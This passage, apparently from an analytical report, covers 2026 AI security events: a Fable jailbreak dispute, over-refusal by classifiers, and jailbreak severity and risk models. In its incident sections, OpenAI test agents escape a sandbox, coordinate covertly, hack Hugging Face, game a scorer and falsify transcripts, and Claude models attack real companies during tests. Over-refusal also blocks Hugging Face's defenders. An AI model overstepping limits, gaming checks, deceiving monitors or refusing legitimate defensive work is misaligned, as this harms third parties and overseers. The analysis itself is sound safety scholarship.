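The same post weakens Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. It lists fixing known flaws as benign and writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable should refuse, and the demonstration code was at least close to being an exploit.

### How many people signed the letter

On Sunday 14 June Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. The best-supported count of signatories is 126, at least 26 of them current or former heads of security. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gave that count later that week. Defense One (2026) counted "30-plus", and Axios counted more than 40 by Sunday evening. The letter was open to new signatures, so all three counts can be right. An obscure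 site, corsummit (2026), claimed over 300 for 15 June, which doesn't fit the others.

The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, thought the letter contradicted itself. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the ban, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down.

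The two arguments are compatible if Fable was slightly better than its rivals. But in that case, three weeks of access to it would have made fairly little difference to defenders or attackers. The letter is good evidence that many experienced people thought the ban was a mistake, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the report when they signed.

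### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's classifiers screen requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with much of security work in between. The company deliberately makes the classifiers too strict, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls the harmless requests that get caught the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

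A jailbreak that only unlocks responses in the margin is minor, because the developer would have been content to allow them. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the user only one specific kind of dangerous help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as a mechanical procedure for rewriting any question so that the model answers it as though it had no safeguards.

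The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because of defence in depth. Suppose an attack needs six kinds of prohibited help, and the company's monitoring has a one-in-four chance of catching the attacker each time he tries a new jailbreak. If he needs six narrow jailbreaks, his chance of going unnoticed is about 18% (0.75^6), compared with 75% if he needs only one universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. To support that monitoring, it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted was losing it goodwill.

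How well this works depends on the monitoring, which has a mixed record. Anthropic banned the hacker in the Mexican case after he had been at work for about a month. One LessWrong commenter objected that outsiders had mostly searched for universal jailbreaks and had not tested all the layers together. The commenter also argued that a patient attacker could switch to another narrow jailbreak whenever one stopped working. In its statement, Anthropic describes thousands of hours of testing by the British institute, the US government and others, but doesn't report how often monitoring caught the testers.

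### What a jailbreak costs and what it gains

Every leading model has been jailbroken, so it is more useful to ask how much skill and effort a jailbreak took than whether one happened. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reports in two sentences that someone bypassed Fable's restrictions. Schneier's readers took this to mean Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, rather than Amazon. One wrote that anyone who calls a product safe and secure should know better. Another considered the effort involved and thought the news meant "not much", because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tricks and more experience than almost anyone has.

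Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's finding, as described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It helps even experts do what existing tools cannot | Weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several flaws, with one demonstration of an exploit |
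| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to guess | An ordinary request, now widely reported |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. An assessor can raise the final level but not lower it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero. Anthropic benefits from that result on its own scale, though Amazon is helping to write the scale.

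Capability gain is measured against what other tools can already do, so the score for the same jailbreak can fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored high for finding it before anyone else, but would score zero for finding it today because every scanner can. A jailbreak therefore also counts as less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if the developer has repaired nothing. This is a fair measure of the harm one model adds, but it would let every company's safeguards weaken together.

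Clymer and colleagues go further and estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent. Their hypothetical developer draws up a set of harmful requests and pays a red team to get them answered. It records how many hours each tester spends getting past the safeguards, adding time for every account ban the tester would have incurred. Experts then estimate how long attackers are willing to work, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. The expected harm in a year is

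R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage done by a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers invest and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. In this model safeguards only slow the attacker down. If getting past them takes E extra weeks, he needs t + E weeks to get as far as he would have got in t weeks with an unprotected model. The harm that the model adds is R with the protected model available, minus R without it.

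Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each attacker gives up after 20 weeks. Without the model, 1% succeed. With an unprotected model, 3% would succeed after 10 weeks and 6% after 20. If attackers spend half their time getting past the safeguards, they make only 10 weeks of progress in 20 weeks, so 3% succeed. The model therefore adds two successful attacks a year with safeguards, compared with five without them. A universal jailbreak that takes no time to use would raise the increase to five again, while a narrow one that saves an afternoon would leave it close to two. If 6% of attackers can already succeed with another model on the market, this one adds no successful attacks even without safeguards, which is essentially Anthropic's defence of Fable.

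Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They designed it to assess the risk from novices with less than $30,000 who need weeks to do large-scale harm, not from state hackers. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. Anthropic got 90 minutes to respond to a technique that it called narrow. But officials had some reason to be impatient, because a cyberattack can do damage in hours, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

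The British institute already measures part of the effort a jailbreak takes by timing its experts' search for a universal one. The gain from a jailbreak is harder to establish, because somebody other than the developer has to run the same tasks on competing models. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the worrying ability was unique to Fable, whether his department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would get the controls lifted.

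### What a ban rewards

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases. A simple calculation supports this claim. If each of 1,000 testers has a 1% chance of finding some minor bypass, the chance that none of them finds one is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. With ten testers, it is about 90%. A developer that expects punishment for any jailbreak can therefore greatly improve its chance of avoiding punishment by inviting fewer testers, without making the model any safer.

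Critics of the ban, including a LessWrong commenter, feared that it would lead developers to test their models less. The visible evidence so far suggests otherwise. Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to submit Fable jailbreaks, promised to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock, and offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. However, outsiders would not know if a company quietly dropped a round of testing, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Developers may also become more selective about which partners test their models, after one partner's chief executive took a finding to the Treasury.

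People also feared that laboratories would understate what their models can do. An administration official had given laboratories a reason to by telling Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. A developer whose new model scores slightly above that level therefore has an incentive to find a test on which it scores slightly below. Nobody has documented a developer doing this, but Anthropic did change its emphasis. It had promoted Mythos as too dangerous for the public, and then spent June explaining how little Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the model and the second is about the model behind its safeguards, but the ban made the second far more useful to the company.

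There were two other recorded responses, and one was negotiation. Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with its partners and has promised the government staff, computing power and early copies of its reports on misuse. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought best. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which is difficult for a company whose main product the government might shut down. A common standard could be better than a phone call with a 90-minute deadline. But companies that negotiate under threat of a ban may settle on whatever satisfies officials, who had just shown that a single bypass mattered a lot to them.

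The other documented response is to block more.

### Fable's new safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. According to *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail to stop the one behavior officials were watching for.

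Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often, and that those requests would go to Opus 4.8, but it did not say how much more often. The only published figure, from the launch, is under 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to stop, and it averages over all users, so it could hide a high rate among security professionals. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would affect only 2% of all sessions. The useful figure would be the share of legitimate security sessions interrupted before and after the change.

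Over-refusal was a problem before the ban too. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers were joking on launch day about basic defensive tasks that Fable wouldn't do. This complaint is more practical than the censorship complaint from people who run open-weight models, because it concerns whether defenders can do their jobs.

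Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the finding would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this was "exactly what happened". She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so the ones that most need help get the weaker model. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid being singled out, while attackers carried on using open-weight and foreign models. She compared this to the 1990s, when American export controls on strong encryption led software makers to ship weak encryption that criminals could break.

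Her argument has a weak point, because Opus 4.8 found the same flaws that Fable found in Amazon's test, and she had used other models' abilities to argue that the ban was pointless. If Opus is nearly as good at these tasks, passing them to Opus annoys defenders but barely hinders them. It hinders them more on harder problems, where Fable is better, but an attacker would also gain most from Fable on those problems. Her point about pressure on other developers is a prediction, and she names no competitor that had tightened its safeguards because of the ban. Defenders did have further difficulties in July, when Hugging Face had trouble using American models to investigate its own breach.

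The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported that by late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 others had signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to give their best models to hospitals, infrastructure providers and similar organisations. That would help defenders whom a laboratory can identify, but not an individual programmer whose debugging request a classifier flags as suspicious.

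To help that programmer, the classifier has to get better at telling requests apart, and Anthropic has shown that this is possible in biology. Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable, while virology and toxicology questions still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for cybersecurity.

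## OpenAI models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's staff, the only people involved, wanted the models to stay in a sandbox. The case is therefore evidence about alignment in a way that GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach are not, because in those cases a criminal or a spy chose the victim.

### From a missing file to a break-in

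OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to exploit the flaw to reveal a hidden code called a flag. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said it had switched off its classifiers and reduced the models' refusals to measure their full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet.

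Two models took part. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers in a version with full safeguards. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The behavior began in training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents started leaving notes too, and soon agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report describes the events that followed.

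| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team saw both in late May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the package service and overloaded it | An alert on 27 June, after which the test continued |
| 5 to 7 July | Lost the message board when OpenAI took the service offline | The takeover of the service, after which testing resumed |
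| 8 to 10 July | Built a new board, got back online and found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins | Nothing |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), they also hacked a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models its users download.

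### How long OpenAI took to notice

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) assumed that an attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face mistook the intrusion for misuse, a confusion Ngo had predicted.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports this detail with an exclamation mark. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. The following day OpenAI told Hugging Face about some stolen logins it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. This was 12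 days after the agents got back onto the internet and nine days after they entered Hugging Face.

In its first statement, OpenAI gave a more flattering impression, saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the incident. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's August timeline supports Reuters on the main point. OpenAI had its own alert, but it concerned OpenAI's network, and the company needed Hugging Face's help to connect the alert to the break-in there.

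The earlier warnings are harder to excuse. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and the break-in happened two weeks later. In September, a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May.

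OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the system OpenAI was using in August, after it had studied the attack, so it may overstate how well the July monitors would have worked.

### What the agents were after

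OpenAI first said that the models were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six unpaid days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

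Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate, and went to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

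The agents that turned to cheating mostly had tasks they could not do. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never took part on the board. About 1,200 did, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

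The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the problem, so it is hard to argue that they simply mistook Hugging Face for part of the test. One noted that its attack on an outside company with a leaked login was "arguably unauthorized" but served the goal. Another held back because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took that as permission. A few read the board, called the hacking unethical and left.

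OpenAI traces much of this to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to copy the original, and earned a high reward for behavior OpenAI did not want. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model.

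The agents could have done this without malice. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack still counts as misalignment because nobody steered the agents towards Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, also says that no human directed the attack.

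This kind of evidence is less secure because agents can tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, making it look as though the agents had run a different command. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little sign of wanting to deceive people, but a developer that relies on such records has to worry about both kinds of deception.

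### Three dismissals

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, posted on Bluesky about Reuters' report that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The hostility of the replies surprised him, and he sorted them into three arguments in his article *A big week for AI denialism*. He discloses at the top that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and benefits when people take AI risk seriously.

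Some thought the attack was a marketing stunt. One user compared the story to a company boasting of a "super duper top secret hyper powerful model". Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, which hacked a partner, that it had failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement had become involved. He took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm of having a model it could not control.

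Others argued that software has no agency, so there was nothing to worry about. A user called Archer wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt". Newton answered that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the incident demonstrated both. He is right that the choice of words matters little to the victim. Archer's argument also fails on its own terms, because the prompt did not mention Hugging Face. It also doesn't explain why some agents joined the attack while others doing the same kind of task refused.

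The third argument was that the models were only reproducing their training data. "It was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi," one user wrote. Newton thought this was probably true to some extent but beside the point, and that self-fulfilling science fiction would be a reason to worry more. The cause still affects the fix, because OpenAI could filter out stories but would have to repair its training tasks if rewards were responsible. OpenAI's evidence points mainly to rewards. Old stories don't explain why cheating increased during training, or why unsolved tasks dominated the board.

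### Safeguards off, a hacking task and a weak sandbox

People who took the incident seriously had better objections. They mostly accepted the danger, which many Bluesky users had dismissed, but disagreed about the cause.

Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, warned in a post against using the incident as proof that alignment techniques don't work, because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training at all. He worried that people concerned about misalignment would overclaim and then look foolish. Scott Alexander quoted the post in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called it a useful reminder but pointed out that OpenAI had so far said only that the classifiers were off.

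Readers of Astral Codex Ten also argued that turning off the guardrails made this an invalid test of alignment. They are partly right. The missing classifiers explain why nothing blocked the agents' commands, but not why the agents issued them. The reduced refusals support the argument better, because OpenAI had deliberately made the models more willing to hack. Still, agreeing to attack a practice program is different from choosing to attack a real company that nobody had mentioned.

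Shlegeris's objection applies better to the internal model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an ordinary commercial product except that OpenAI reduced its safeguards for the test. A few Sol agents also broke into Hugging Face or copied private data from it. They played a much smaller part, which is consistent with product training making a difference, but the two models also differed in other ways.

OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that customers get with ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the incident is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT would do the same. But a hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be seven, and one agent was enough to find the logins and share them. The finding also means that much of the good behavior came from the surrounding system, which a developer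 may remove for testing.

Another objection is that OpenAI told the models to hack. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that the models had gone far beyond the task, and that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete it.

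David Spies, whom Alexander quotes, partly supports Woodward. He argued that ExploitGym is badly designed because a program may have several flaws, and a model that exploits the wrong one fails without any indication of which one the designers had in mind. Stealing the answer may then look like the only sure way to pass. Alexander concluded that the models disobeyed instructions to use the intended method but did what their training had given them an incentive to do.

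Woodward's account does not easily explain why some agents sacrificed their assigned tasks to help others cheat, which is not what they were asked to do. These agents tried to crash the program they had been told to attack, to see whether the package service would then supply an easier version. Other agents had recruited them, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. If the experiment failed, the recruited agents would almost certainly fail their own tasks.

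Many security professionals blamed poor containment. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, called the testing itself "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have fully isolated the test environment from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the environment was not well sandboxed or well monitored. One of Alexander's readers compared OpenAI to someone who keeps a dangerous dog behind a poor fence. Another argued that software had been "going rogue" since the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. This reader feared that programmers would "think really hard about alignment" while still storing passwords in plain text.

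They have a strong case against OpenAI, which had four chances to act before the break-in: the late-May sighting, the June alert, the July outage and the restart of testing. A properly isolated sandbox would have protected Hugging Face even from a badly misaligned model. But the weak sandbox explains only how the models got out, not why they tried, which is the question of misalignment. Customers also routinely give their own agents internet access, because agents can't do much of the work they want without it, so those agents have no such isolation to strengthen.

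### Which model defended Hugging Face?

After the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen passwords in the log were not sent outside the company for analysis.

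That is a clear case of over-refusal, and a more serious one than the blocked debugging requests that Fable's users complained about. Willison thought it was the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models was harming security. Newton blamed the Trump administration for forcing American companies to limit what their models would do. Hugging Face did not say which models had refused, so the refusals can't be tied to the classifier that Anthropic added after the Fable ban. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

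GLM-5.2's role grew as others retold the story. Hugging Face had said that its alert system used unnamed language models to detect the attack, and that GLM-5.2 analysed the log. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used the Chinese model "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credited GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". According to Alexander, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, shared posts describing the model's "heroic stand".

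Alexander objected that GLM-5.2 had stopped nothing, had "just looked over a transcript after the fact", and had not identified the culprit. He was right about the model's role, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues suggests that no defender's AI ended the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had not helped them trick the scorer. But Alexander overstated the attack's success when he wrote that the attackers got everything they wanted, since they never found what they needed to know about the scorer.

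Delangue had reasons to prefer the version in which AI saved the day. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it benefits when people value them. He said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that AI safety "will be solved in the open", and he later asked for $100 million to help build defences with open and closed models. OpenAI had little reason to correct him because, as Alexander noted, that version sounds better for the company than one in which nobody saved the day.

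On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 40 organisations, including Hugging Face. It argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) noted that Washington was debating whether to restrict such models. Newton thought the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort, and Nvidia does sell the chips people need to run their own models.

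The incident supports a narrower conclusion than Nvidia's: before an attack, defenders need to arrange access to a model that will read attack data. They could use an open-weight model or get vetted access to a commercial one. OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access after the incident, but using it would still mean sending sensitive data to another company.

Neither option answers the usual objection to open-weight models, which is that criminals can use them too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that nobody can revoke or update a model's weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia replied that closed models can also be misused. That is true, and OpenAI's closed models had just caused the damage, but OpenAI could shut them down when it found out, which it could not have done with open-weight models on a stranger's computer.

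### The letter and the pauses

In the weeks after the incident, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Amodei added his name after publication. Sam Altman did not sign, according to Alexander, but OpenAI's official account appeared to endorse the letter.

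Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, read the letter as an attempt to solve a coordination problem. Each company fears that if it slows down alone, a competitor will build the dangerous system anyway, and the United States and China have the same fear about each other. Stopping becomes easier if everyone knows that the others would stop too. Sceptics complained that the letter committed nobody to anything specific, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was too little, too late. Alexander thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it. The incident probably made people more willing to sign, but the letter is about AI development in general, and its organisers may have been working on it before July.

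OpenAI also halted all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of the month. The company said this had caused significant costs and delays. It began requiring its reasoning monitors on training and tests that involve its most capable models and tools. It also began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible.

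Despite those measures, a research model later gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that frontier training now ran without live internet access, that its strongest models continually tested the containment, and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use.

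After the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In mid-November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups would work inside the company as embedded assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This arrangement improves on the summer's investigation, which covered mainly one week in July and left out the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response. Its value will depend on whether the assessors can examine things OpenAI would prefer they not see.

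### Do the costs fit a marketing stunt?

Alexander thought the summer pause counted against the marketing theory, because OpenAI would not invent an incident that made it stop training. He promised to "eat crow" if the company turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway. Outsiders can't check how much the pauses disrupted OpenAI's work. Some of the disruption may have been unavoidable, since OpenAI promises in its safety framework to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

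There is better evidence that nobody staged the attack. Hugging Face had its own logs of the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew it was involved. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 had no such outside check. Hugging Face also reported the attack to the FBI, so if OpenAI had staged it, Hugging Face would have had to report a false crime. The METR and Redwood researchers then read the agents' records and found a larger and more organised attack than OpenAI had first described.

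It is more plausible that the failure was real and OpenAI tried to benefit from it. Its first announcement called the models' abilities "state-of-the-art", explained how useful such models could be to defenders and invited readers to apply for access. Reuters noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible sale of shares. But OpenAI was also seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model, only weeks after officials had forced Fable offline over a far less serious problem. Announcing that its models had escaped and hacked a company put that approval at risk. The September pause was even worse publicity, because it suggested that the first repairs had not been enough.

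Public reaction also affects what laboratories will do next. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, argued that OpenAI deserved credit for two decisions that had made the incident more embarrassing. It had tested models with their refusals reduced, which is necessary to learn what they can do but creates a risk that they will do it. A laboratory that skipped those tests would have had no break-in to explain. OpenAI had also avoided training models against monitors that read their reasoning, since that might teach them to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. A laboratory that had trained its models this way might never have found out why they broke in.

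## Claude attacks real systems during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its test records and found that Claude had attacked outside organisations too. Anthropic first blamed a faulty set-up. Six weeks later, after testing that explanation, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned.

All the attacks happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Like the tasks in OpenAI's test, these exercises require a model to hack its way to a hidden flag. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open. Anthropic also didn't tell Claude which systems it could attack.

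As usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses against hackers. But the models kept their ordinary safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That makes their behavior harder to dismiss than that of OpenAI's models, whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for its test.

| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did to outsiders | How it ended |
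|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
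| Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry, and it could reach the real one | Published a malicious package and used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

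The attacks took place in seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The registry removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. When Anthropic first published its findings, it had reached two of the three victims it then knew about, and neither had noticed the attack.

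### From a faulty set-up to misalignment

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic said Claude was wrong, but arguably reasonable, to think the real companies were part of the test, because its instructions said it was offline. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, stopped once it recognised that a company was real.

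The first reports relied on this account, with some changes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the explanation that a misunderstanding had left the connection open. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment, a description that fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Willison (2026) thought the incidents were turning into "something of a pattern", though he found Anthropic's less impressive than OpenAI's.

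By 31 August Anthropic was describing two alignment failures as well as an operational one. Its full assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. It calls the first failure biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew its claim that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. Anthropic had based that claim "solely on what Claude said it believed".

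A model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't show why it attacked. It may sincerely believe that the company is a prop, in which case it would stop if it learned otherwise. Or it may be set on finishing the task and accept whatever view of the company lets it continue. The first problem calls for a better test environment and the second for better training, since a model set on finishing its task might find a similar excuse elsewhere.

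Some practitioners accepted the new explanation. Gooding (2026) named the two alignment failures in the headline, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages and lists Anthropic as a customer. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* emphasised the test design, arguing that each condition the exercises shared was a design decision. Anthropic did choose to run the models without cyber safeguards, and nobody had told Claude what was off limits. But the faulty design does not excuse the models' behaviour, just as OpenAI's weak sandbox did not.

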